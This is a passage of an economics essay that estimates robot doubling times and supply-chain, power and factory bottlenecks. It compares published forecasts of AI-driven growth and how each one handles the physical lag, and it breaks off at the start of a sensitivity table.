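### Whether a payback period is a doubling time

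Both calculations work out a machine's payback period, the time it takes to earn back its price, and treat it as a doubling time. But doubling the number of machines also requires building them, and the payback period doesn't measure how long that takes. A taxi may earn back its price in a year, but it can't build another taxi, so its owner can buy a second one only if a carmaker has one to sell.

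The $240,000 figure assumes that a robot's work sells at today's wages, but with hundreds of millions of robots competing for the same jobs, each would earn less. The cost of making a robot would fall too, though probably by less, because materials and land would not get cheaper the way labor would. A better long-run measure would be the number of robot-hours needed to make a robot and its share of the factories, mines and power stations behind it, but nobody has published a good estimate of that number.

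Even if we accept a payback period of one year, the doubling time depends on how much of the earnings goes into new robots and how long each robot lasts. If T is the payback period, r the reinvested share and L the robot's average life, all in years, then

growth rate = r/T − 1/L,

and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate. The next table shows the doubling time, in years, for a payback period of one year.

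| Share of earnings spent on new robots and factories | Robots last 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.3 | Never |
| 25% | 4.6 | 14 | Never |

If owners reinvest all their earnings and the robots last, the stock of robots doubles in slightly less than the payback period, because new robots start earning before a year is up. But owners rarely reinvest everything, and rich countries typically invest between a fifth and a quarter of their income. Durability matters as much as reinvestment. Lambert reports that Musk listed keeping Optimus from wearing out after a month among the problems Tesla still has to solve.

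Outside investors can push the reinvested share above 100 per cent for a time. This explains how the number of humanoids can double every six months when hardly any of them produce enough to cover their costs. Investors, governments and research laboratories are paying for robots in the hope of later returns, and this growth can stop quickly if the returns don't come.

### From 60,000 humanoids to 100 million

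A hundred million humanoids would be enough to matter to the world economy. They would add about 3 per cent to the world's workforce if each did the work of one person, and about 8 per cent if each did the work of three. Growing from 60,000 to 100 million requires 10.7 doublings, which would take about 11 years at one doubling a year or 21 years at one every two years. It would take 64 years at six years per doubling, Forethought's figure for the latest doubling of all robots, and 75 years at IFR's figure of seven.

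Musk expects 100 million humanoids by 2031, according to the first of the two EconoTimes reports. If he means the end of that year, their number would have to double every five to six months for five years. This is about the pace of 2026, so he is in effect assuming that the present boom won't slow. Market researchers expect it to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030 and annual growth of nearly 95 per cent, which is close to one doubling a year. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's forecast that annual shipments of advanced robots could pass a million by the early 2030s. At those rates the world would have around a million humanoids at the end of 2030. If the number then kept doubling every year, it would reach 100 million only in the later 2030s.

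Forethought expects the doubling time to shorten as more robots are built. An industry's costs usually fall as it makes more of a product, and economists call the relation between cumulative production and cost an experience curve. If robots cost half as much to make, the same effort produces twice as many, so the doubling time halves. Forethought found no trustworthy curve for robots, so it uses other industries. Costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of cumulative production for hardware, after two to ten for energy technologies and after about three for the economy as a whole. For computer chips, they halved after a fifth of a doubling. Forethought expects the growth rate for robots to double after one to five doublings.

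This makes a large difference over 10.7 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the remaining 4.7 take about a year, for a total of 5.5 years. The next table gives the number of years from 60,000 humanoids to 100 million under other assumptions.

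| Doubling time halves after | First doubling takes 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 | 21 | 64 |
| 5 doublings | 8 | 15 | 46 |
| 3 doublings | 5.5 | 11 | 33 |
| 1 doubling | 2 | 4 | 12 |

The speed of learning matters about as much as the initial doubling time. There would be 100 million humanoids in 11 years if the initial doubling time were two years and costs fell as they do in the economy as a whole, or if the initial doubling time were one year and there were no learning.

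Manufacturers will probably learn quickly how to make the parts of a humanoid that are new. 卜 reports that Tesla workers still assemble the hand and forearm from more than 100 screws and other small parts, and engineers usually cut that sort of cost quickly. But motors, batteries, cameras and aluminium frames are old products. Factories have already made billions of electric motors, so doubling the number of humanoids adds little to the world's experience of making them.

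The curves may also overstate the effect of extra production. In most industries, production grew steadily while research and general technology also improved, so the data can't easily separate learning by making from progress that would have come with time. To the extent that costs fell because of the latter, building robots at a faster rate would not make them cheaper sooner. Lower costs also let an investor order more robots for the same money, but a factory that costs half as much may still take just as long to build.

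Experience curves give absurd results when extended very far. Forethought calculates that sunlight could power 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times the number built by 2025. If costs kept falling at its fastest assumed rate all the way to that number, the robot population would end up doubling in less than a second. Forethought presents this as the aggressive end of a rough calculation, but it is better read as a reason to use experience curves only for the next few doublings, while the product still resembles the one in the data.

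### Parts and materials

One way to estimate how much the supply chain would have to grow is to count actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move a robot's joints. If each humanoid has 30 actuators, building 100 million humanoids takes 3 billion. According to 卜, the motors and precision gears that Tesla buys come largely from China, and some suppliers that make good parts in small batches can't maintain the quality in large ones. Tesla is pressing suppliers to build plants outside China and offering larger orders in return. Each of those plants needs its own grinding machines and trained staff, so orders for robots lead to orders for machine tools, whose makers also have limited capacity.

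Assembly has similar problems. 卜 reports that fixtures on the Optimus line do not always hold parts in the right position, because the parts are much smaller than a car's and have to fit more precisely. As a result, more robots need rework. Problems like these are normal in a new factory and engineers usually solve them within months, so they are a better reason to expect a delay than a lasting limit on output.

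Special materials, such as the rare-earth magnets in small, powerful motors, are likely to limit robot production more than the total amount of raw material. A hundred million humanoids at 60 kilograms each would weigh 6 million tonnes, less than a twentieth of the material carmakers use every year. If each robot needed 3 kilograms of magnets, 100 million would take 300,000 tonnes, a little more than the world now makes in a year, and most of that output comes from China. This demand would probably be manageable if spread evenly over eleven years, but if robot output doubled every year, half of the robots would be built in the last year. Robot makers would then need more than half of today's annual magnet production, on top of what cars and wind turbines use.

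Those who expect an industrial explosion reply that raw materials have never capped economic growth, because firms responded to scarcity by finding substitutes, using less or opening new mines. They add that robots could do the mining. This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling but a weaker one against a delay, because a new mine typically takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. In ten years, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year expands by about a third, while a robot fleet that doubles every year grows a thousandfold. Expanding an existing mine or redesigning a motor to use weaker magnets is faster, and AI may help find such designs, but each redesign needs its own factory tooling.

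### Electricity

Running 100 million humanoids would take a little over 1 per cent of the world's electricity. At an average of 500 watts for 20 hours a day, they would use 365 terawatt-hours a year, less than half of the typical annual increase in world generation in recent years. If each robot also needed a kilowatt of computing in a data centre, the total would be three times as high. Power for the robots themselves would become a limit only at much larger numbers. Ten billion of them would use more electricity than the world generates today, even without the data centres. At one doubling a year, the fleet would grow from 100 million to ten billion in less than seven years.

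Getting power to a new factory is a more immediate problem. In recent years, buyers of large transformers have often waited two to four years for delivery, and connecting a large site to the grid in the United States can take several years. Robot factories also compete for this equipment with AI data centres, whose owners can usually pay more. A company can avoid much of the wait by taking over a site that already has a strong connection, as Tesla has done in Fremont, or by putting solar panels and batteries next to the factory. Suitable old sites are limited, though, so the first few doublings should be easier than the later ones.

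### Buildings and permits

Forethought says it takes one to two years to build a new factory, a little less than the average for large American projects, and less than a year when builders prioritize speed. Tesla's Shanghai plant, for example, began construction in January 2019 and was making cars before the end of the year. Tesla's plant near Berlin took about two years from the start of construction to its opening in March 2022, partly because the final permit came late. The two plants had the same owner and made similar cars, so the difference shows how much local conditions affect construction time.

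A wait between paying for a factory and receiving its robots slows growth even if the factory itself costs no more. The earnings of today's fleet pay for robots that arrive later, and by then the fleet is larger, so the new robots are a smaller proportion of it. If w is the wait in years, the formula with full reinvestment becomes

growth rate = e^(−growth rate × w)/T − 1/L.

If robots pay for themselves in one year and last five years, the doubling time is 0.9 years without a wait, 1.6 years with a one-year wait and 2.1 years with a two-year wait. A two-year wait therefore accounts for most of the difference between Forethought's estimate and the two-year doubling times of solar panels and smartphones.

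Forethought expects companies to convert plants that now make other things, so robot production could grow fast before anyone needs a new building. Tesla reportedly closed its Model S and Model X lines in Fremont in early May 2026, and it announced robot production there in October. Musk eventually wants to sell the Optimus robot for $20,000 to $30,000, about the price of a small car. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If they converted a fifth of their capacity and each lost car made room for one robot, they could make 18 million robots a year and reach 100 million in less than six years, even if production never doubled after the conversion. This estimate is optimistic, because a car's body shop and paint shop are useless for making finger joints. But it shows that existing industry could make 100 million humanoids if the robots are good enough for people to want them.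 Growth beyond that would be harder, because robot makers would have run out of spare factories to convert.

### Testing new designs

Testing whether robots last also takes time. If a buyer wants a robot that works 6,000 hours a year for five years, a test of all 30,000 hours takes almost three and a half years even if the robot never stops. Testing a thousand robots for 30 hours each gives the same number of hours, but would not reveal a gear that wears out after a year. Engineers can shorten the test by running joints hotter and under heavier loads than normal, and AI can predict some kinds of wear from simulations. Engineers then need to check the predictions against real gears, and they have to start the test again after a major change to the hand.

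Most companies will sell robots before they finish such tests. Tesla plans to lease its first robots so that it can take them back for repair or upgrades, which limits customers' risk but leaves Tesla with the cost of any flaw. Finding a flaw late is more expensive when the fleet is growing rapidly. If the fleet doubles every year and a faulty gear fails after 18 months, there will be 2.8 times as many robots by the time the first gears break, and nearly all of them may need the same repair.

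## How published growth forecasts treat the physical lag

Most published growth forecasts represent robots, building sites and factory shutdowns with only one or two numbers, such as the share of tasks that firms will automate within ten years. Adjusting one of these numbers can change a forecast a great deal. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) shows how widely the results vary. In 2023 alone, the McKinsey Global Institute expected AI to add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, Goldman Sachs expected 1.5 points, and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8.

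The table below compares some later forecasts. The figures in the first three rows come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that applies one formula to different economists' assumptions. The highest forecasts come from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) and from an Epoch AI model explained in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue for something in between. Most entries in the last column are rough calculations from the models' equations.

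| Forecast | Predicted effect | Where the physical lag enters | If that assumption changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points a year more TFP growth | AI affects 20% of the economy, and firms automate 23% of that in ten years | 0.2 points if AI affects 60% |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 points a year | Firms automate half of the affected tasks | 0.3 points if they automate 23% |
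| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2.1 points a year to 2030 | AI does only cognitive work, and reaches 60% of the affected tasks | 0.8 points if it reaches 20% |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Growth of 2.5 to 2.6% by 2075 | Machines take over the remaining tasks as slowly as in the past | Growth eventually explodes if σ is 0.5 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computing pace | Growth of 13% by 2040 | No lag: all machines improve like computers from about 2020 | 13% by about 2055 if this begins in 2035 |
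| Erdil and Besiroglu | Even odds of growth above 30% by 2100 | Cost of robots, slow investment, scarce land and energy | A $30,000 robot per AI worker doubles the saving rate that one of their arguments needs |
| Potlogea and Ho | Growth above 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks | Fast investment costs more, but robots and diffusion are missing | 12% at 40% of tasks, with three economic obstacles added |
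| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4 to 5% as a baseline for 10 to 15 years | Slow automation and scarce physical inputs | Growth above 10% in the last five years if the same gain starts ten years late |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% after rapid AI progress | Personal judgement about the two decades after 2030 | AI experts expect 5.3% from the same AI |

### Multiplying shares of tasks

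Daron Acemoglu's forecast multiplies four numbers:

The TFP gain equals the share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI, times the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, times the average cost saving, times labour's share of value added.

With Acemoglu's inputs, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with inputs of 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.57, which give 6.8 per cent. Their result is ten times as high because their exposed share is 3 times Acemoglu's, their profitable share 2.2 times and their cost saving 1.5 times.

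The physical lag affects both the exposed share and the profitable share. Software alone leaves most manual work unexposed, so capable robots would raise the exposed share. The profitable share depends on what it costs to install AI. If a small plant's owner decides against an inspection camera because it would take seven years to pay for itself, that task adds nothing to the forecast. The formula doesn't include timing. The economists spread the gain over ten years. If it took twenty, the total gain would be the same, but the yearly figure would be half as large.

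Both forecasts predate AI agents that can finish a day's programming alone, so they are now mainly useful for their method. Korinek and colleagues updated the inputs in September 2026 for three scenarios that run to 2030. The MIT Stone Center calculates that these add 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Only the extreme scenario exceeds Aghion and Bunel's figure from two years earlier. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions about AI in an interactive version.

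Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports scenarios in which AI makes GDP 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been. These gains are more than twice those in TFP, which are 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent. The rest of the GDP gain has to come from more labour or capital. In the extreme scenario it can't come from labour, because unemployment reaches nearly 12 per cent. By ordinary growth accounting, the stock of buildings, computers and other equipment would then have to be roughly half to two thirds larger than without AI. Building that much by 2030 would be very difficult, even though AI in this scenario does only cognitive work.

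According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent a year. That rate also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI could affect half of all tasks and that firms use it for 60 per cent of the work in those tasks. If firms used it for only 20 per cent, the formula would give a total factor productivity (TFP) gain of about 5 per cent instead of 14.

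### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

The static formula for perfect automation holds the list of automated tasks fixed, but Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which the list grows. New ideas make machines more productive. Once a machine becomes cheaper than a worker at some task, firms automate that task and output rises. Part of the extra output pays for research, which produces more ideas and more automation, in a loop that Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

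New ideas also get harder to find, which slows the feedback loop. In the model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to research spending divided by the cube of the existing stock of ideas. When the stock doubles, research spending therefore has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Jones and Tonetti also assume that workers get only 0.5 per cent better each year at the tasks left to them, and with σ at 0.3, slow progress on those tasks holds back the whole economy.

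Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950, and the simulation based on the past uses the same gap. In the March 2026 version, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. In Jones's slides from May, growth reaches 2.6 per cent and the income gain is 15 per cent.

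In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The March results showed growth of just over 6 per cent in 2030 and nearly 10 per cent in 2040, with income becoming infinite shortly before 2060. The May slides raise the growth figures to 7.3 and 13 per cent. Infinite income is impossible, so the last few years of the simulation are useful only as a sign that growth would become extremely fast.

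This fast simulation leaves out the physical lag. It assumes that everything from casting to nursing starts improving at the computer industry's pace around 2020, when growth in the May version is already 4.7 per cent. The American economy grew by 2.4 per cent in 2025, according to the survey results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), so the simulation's dates are already too early. If the general speed-up began in 2035, the whole path would come about fifteen years later, and growth would reach 13 per cent around 2055.

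Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three assumptions about the distant future: that machines eventually do every task, that people always keep 3 per cent of them, or that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the historical pace, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. People still did about 19 per cent of tasks in 2023, and machines take over roughly 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate the human share would take more than a century to fall to 3 per cent, or somewhat less if automation speeds up as it does in the model. Until then there are plenty of other tasks to automate, so it matters little whether the last few can be automated. At the computing pace of 4 per cent a year, the human share would reach 3 per cent in less than fifty years.

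A forecaster who is interested only in the years before 2050 can therefore usually leave open whether robots will ever do everything. The pace of automation matters much more. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ, which is approximately

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%,

where x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. The historical pace puts it just below 1, and the computing pace puts it at about 2. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the historical figure to 1.3, so even automation at its old pace would eventually cause an explosion.

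A more exact formula gives Φ = 0.95 for the historical pace if capital's long-run share of income is 36 per cent, the figure the March paper uses. The paper's other parameters imply a share of 41 per cent, which would make Φ about 1.13. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and the discrepancy matters more for the next century than for growth before 2075. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually rise to 19 per cent a year, so fast growth in their slow simulation is delayed for a very long time rather than ruled out.

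Coey questions whether ideas will stay as hard to find once AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work. If doubling the stock of ideas required only four times as much research instead of eight, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest simulation. It attributes almost all of the difference to expecting general-purpose robots earlier, around 2030. It estimates that Jones's slower simulation implies such robots will arrive in the 2040s or later.

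### How investment in AI workers could make growth explode

Jones and Tonetti treat human labour as scarce for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu instead consider an economy in which AI can do most jobs, so investors can pay for more workers as well as more machines.

If such an economy doubles its machines, buildings and AI workers, and nothing else is scarce, output doubles. Spending on research doubles too, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that this eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, a gain of 25 per cent. Output is then 2.5 times its old level and can pay for an even larger expansion, so growth accelerates. If land or some other fixed input limited the direct gain in output to 60 per cent, the productivity gain would bring output to double its old level, and the growth rate would stay constant. Physical limits therefore have to be quite restrictive to prevent acceleration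 in this model.

Even without new ideas, growth could exceed 30 per cent if AI workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that one AI worker must cost no more than

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

One paper estimates that enough computing to match a human brain costs $15,000. At that price, growth would pass 30 per cent with a saving rate of 20 per cent, which is normal for a rich country. The amount of computing needed is very uncertain, though. If matching a brain takes ten times as much, the paper found explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices.

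The $15,000 also excludes the cost of a robot body. If every AI worker needed a $30,000 body, the top of the price range Musk wants for Optimus, the necessary saving rate would be 43 per cent, about as much as China saves. With a $100,000 body it would be 83 per cent, which is unrealistic. Many AI workers would need no body, and one robot might do the work of several people, so the true rate is probably lower than these figures, but it is clearly higher than the rate calculated for software alone.

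Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that a steady pace of automation would bring most of its growth at the end. When machines take over a task, the people and equipment that used to do it can move to the remaining tasks. If machines do the automated tasks at negligible cost, each step multiplies output by

(old remaining share / new remaining share)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The next table gives the growth from automating one more per cent of all tasks.

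| Share of tasks not yet automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 100 to 99% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Falls from 50 to 49% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Falls from 10 to 9% | 16% | 23% |
| Falls from 5 to 4% | 38% | 56% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the human share of tasks in American business fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 45 per cent in 1975, 28 per cent in 2000 and 19 per cent in 2023. The annual decline shrank from 0.9 percentage points to 0.4, but stayed between 1.6 and 1.9 per cent of the tasks people still did. If that continues, automation will keep adding about the same amount to growth, with no final surge. If machines instead took over 1 per cent of all tasks every year, growth would look ordinary for decades and then explode.

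This evidence favours the slower forecasts, although it relies on ChatGPT's dating of past automation. Earlier machines mostly took over physical tasks one at a time. If someone built a truly general robot, it could take over many of the remaining tasks within a few years, and the past would no longer be a good guide.

### Whether physical bottlenecks would prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth, several of which concern the physical world. They point out that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if land use had to rise in proportion to output, output could still grow about 67-fold. That would take sixteen years at 30 per cent a year, so such limits could not prevent a period of explosive growth,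 though they would eventually end it.

Slow investment is a more serious obstacle. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15 per cent, so 30 per cent would require only a doubling of the best rate, with AI to help. But growth that fast would also require an economy to use its capital much more productively. If capital is worth three times annual output, expanding it by 30 per cent takes 90 per cent of output, before replacing any worn-out machines. If capital were worth only one year's output, 30 per cent would be enough. Running factories day and night would help lower the ratio of capital to output, but roads, power lines and houses are already in use around the clock.

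Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the more compelling objections. In their model, automating nine tenths of all tasks raises output a hundredfold at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's static formula gives only a tenfold gain, because it leaves the freed people and machines idle. A hundredfold rise means growth of about 30 per cent a year if it takes eighteen years, but 12 per cent if it takes forty. Erdil and Besiroglu think thirty to forty years is the slowest plausible transition from AI's first noticeable economic effects to full automation. Their main reason is that the computing needed for training probably doesn't differ enough between easy and hard tasks to cause a longer delay, which does little to show how long it would take to build the robots.

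They also doubt that regulation could hold growth down for decades. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out. This is better evidence that an invention will spread to other countries than that a particular factory will get its permit quickly.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate most of the objections they consider "unlikely" to block explosive growth, but put the overall odds of such growth at only about even. These judgments can be compatible. If nine independent objections each had a 7 per cent chance of being decisive, there would be a 52 per cent chance that none was. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the objections are not independent, because several become stronger if σ is low. An earlier review, by Tom Davidson in 2021, put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 per cent if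 AI became sufficiently advanced.

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates the transition year by year. Investment in chips and AI research lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment. The model's closest equivalent to a physical lag is its adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand the stock of equipment quickly. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE doesn't explicitly model diffusion or the robots needed for manual work.

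Under the model's standard settings, which correspond to σ of about 0.6, growth can exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. Growth passes 30 per cent when AI has automated 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12 per cent when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks.

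GATE predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal investment in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. They can't fully explain why actual investment was so much lower, but one reason they suggest is that nobody knew what it would cost to automate physical tasks. GATE is therefore more useful for estimating the effects of a given amount of automation than for predicting when that automation will happen. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which AI does about 30 per cent of all work in 2030 and growth reaches 15 per cent, offers a rough check on those effects. Although the two models are quite different, both predict very fast growth if firms hand over that much work to AI.

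### Hammond's objections and the replies

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), FAI economist Samuel Hammond criticised the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. He expects AI to speed up growth dramatically for a time but doubts that the world economy could ever sustain growth of 30 per cent a year.

Hammond argues that the models of explosive growth are circular, because growth without limit follows easily once investment can produce every input. In practice, he says, each additional worker adds less unless technology also improves. Research is also running into diminishing returns, since American research effort has to double every thirteen years to keep growth constant. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation already includes these diminishing returns, because it uses a gain of only 25 per cent from doubling research.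 But Hammond is right that their estimate comes from an economy with human researchers, and the gain might shrink if AI increased research a thousandfold.

Hammond also says that increasing returns in one business don't add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria might get more efficient as it grows, but eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, which require different ideas. This is a good objection to a model with a single product, but it is less convincing against general-purpose robots, since the same robot could learn to make both pizza and hamburgers.

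His argument about consumption is harder to dismiss. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, they would eventually build factories without customers. People also keep paying for human service, such as a barista pouring coffee that a machine could pour. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people consume far less than the rich do today. Raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times, even without new products. That leaves enough demand for many years of fast growth, as long as ordinary people have the income to buy the goods.

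Finally, Hammond thinks existing institutions could not survive such rapid change, which he compares to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds. He considers China's growth a poor precedent because China was catching up from a low base. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu answers that growth has already accelerated greatly twice, after the invention of farming and during the Industrial Revolution, so another acceleration would fit the long historical pattern. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that faster growth is impossible, but those accelerations took generations. Catch-up growth shows that construction crews and factories can expand by 10 per cent a year, but not how fast they could adopt machines that nobody has used before.

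Hammond forecasts a series of S-curves as AI spreads through one industry after another. Together they would produce a temporary surge in growth, and the faster the surge, the sooner it would end. Over the next few decades, this forecast is compatible with many of the faster simulations.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of output

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easy to mistake for forecasts of economic growth. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. It expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone covers one occupation whose members mostly work on screens.

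The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked a panel about a much broader milestone, when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, said 2047. These dates are two decades later than the 2027 forecast partly because the question covers so many jobs, so they don't directly contradict it. Neither milestone includes electricians, nurses or foundry workers, so using either date as the start of rapid growth in physical output would leave out the whole physical lag.

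*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible link between the two kinds of forecast. In its model, better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of work in other sectors leads to a singularity (growth without limit) within six years. On that timeline, if AI fully automated software research in 2027, the singularity would arrive by about 2033. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of tasks advances fast enough. Most of what forecasters who expect slower growth dispute is whether physical work can be automated that fast, so adding six years to the date AI reaches a given capability also requires a separate estimate of how quickly robots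 will spread.

Surveys of growth expectations give much lower figures. Karger and colleagues found that the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run. Economists gave the scenario with the fastest AI progress by 2030 a 14 per cent chance. Even if they were certain of that scenario, the median economist's forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only about one percentage point, to 3.5 per cent.

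The survey doesn't separate the reasons for this caution. One economist who answered 3.5 per cent might expect robots to spread slowly, while another might believe automation adds little even after it has spread. They would respond very differently to news of a cheap, reliable robot.

*AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports a more optimistic but less precise Financial Times survey from October 2026, in which 54 per cent of 94 economists expected many or almost all G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI within ten years. "Significantly" could mean half a percentage point a year or several, so the result is consistent with both Aghion and Bunel's forecast and one of much faster growth.

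Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, heavy spending on the things AI automates, willing buyers and investors, no destructive cyberattacks, and an explosion in technology from automated research. Scarce physical inputs could prevent such growth even if AI did all the cognitive work. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. Winning would only weakly support their baseline, since they would also win with growth of 8 or even 12 per cent.

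The first statistics are closer to the slow forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far. It attributes the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to developments that began before generative AI spread. The staff completed most of the analysis in June 2026, so it misses the strongest current models. The analysis also can't rule out the fast forecasts in which growth surges only after machines have taken over most of the remaining tasks.

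Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be in a given year before choosing a growth rate. If income per person doubles in 15 years, growth averages 4.7 per cent a year. The physical lag changes when that growth happens. If growth stayed at 2 per cent for the first ten years while firms built robots and rebuilt factories, income would have to grow by more than 10 per cent a year for the last five to reach the same level. A forecaster who expects a long lag and a large eventual gain should therefore expect a period of very fast growth, unless the gain is spread over many more years.

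## Working out a forecast with the lag included

A forecaster can combine a level gain with an adoption curve in a few lines of arithmetic. The forecast below illustrates this with guessed inputs, which readers can replace with their own. It is most useful for finding out which guesses have a large effect on the result.

### Spreading one gain along an S-curve

Start with AI that does only screen work. If it eventually does all cognitive work perfectly, output rises by 19 per cent at σ = 0.3, or by 48 per cent if everyone it displaces moves into the remaining jobs. Call the eventual output multiple G, so that G is 1.19 or 1.48. Suppose productive use follows an S-curve and takes T years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual level. If use is at 10 per cent in year 0, then after t years

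use = 1/(1 + 9^(1 − 2t/T)).

The simplest link to output is to let its logarithm rise in proportion to use, so that half of the eventual use brings half of ln(G). The curve is steepest at the halfway point, where use rises by ln(81)/4, or about 1.1, divided by T each year. This gives

peak extra growth = 1.1 × ln(G)/T.

For the 19 per cent gain, the logarithm of 1.19 is 0.174, and growth peaks at 1.9 percentage points above its old rate if T is 10 years, or 0.6 points above if T is 30. The 48 per cent gain adds 4.3 points at the peak over 10 years and 1.4 over 30. Average extra growth over the T years is about a quarter lower than the peak. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, reason the same way about generative AI. They expect it to raise the level of productivity, and say its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy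 reaches the higher level.

Past general-purpose technologies provide a rough check on T. Syverson estimates that they added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. For the boost from AI to peak in that range, T has to be between 13 and 19 years for a 19 per cent gain, and between 29 and 43 years for a 48 per cent gain. A forecaster who expects both the larger gain and a ten-year spread is therefore predicting a peak boost about three times the top of Syverson's range.

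### Adding robots

The next step is to assume that robots take over physical work after a delay, reaching 10 per cent of their eventual use D years from now and 90 per cent T years after that. A share r of today's spending is on work that neither AI nor robots ever do. At σ = 0.3, the formula for perfect automation gives an eventual output multiple of (1/r)^(3/7). If r is 20 per cent, output ends up at 1.99 times its level without AI. Automating screen work accounts for a factor of 1.19, and robots account for the remaining factor of 1.675.

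The baseline takes 2026 as year 0 for AI on screens and sets D at 10 years, r at 20 per cent and T at 20 years for both AI and robots. In year 10, AI is at 50 per cent of its eventual use and robots are at 10 per cent. The logarithm of output is therefore higher by 0.174 × 0.5 + 0.516 × 0.1, or 0.139, which is a gain of 15 per cent.

In the next table, each row except the last halves or doubles one input and keeps the others fixed. The first three columns of figures show the extra output compared with an economy without AI.

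| Assumption | Year 10, per cent | Year 20, per cent | Year 40, per cent | Peak extra growth, points |
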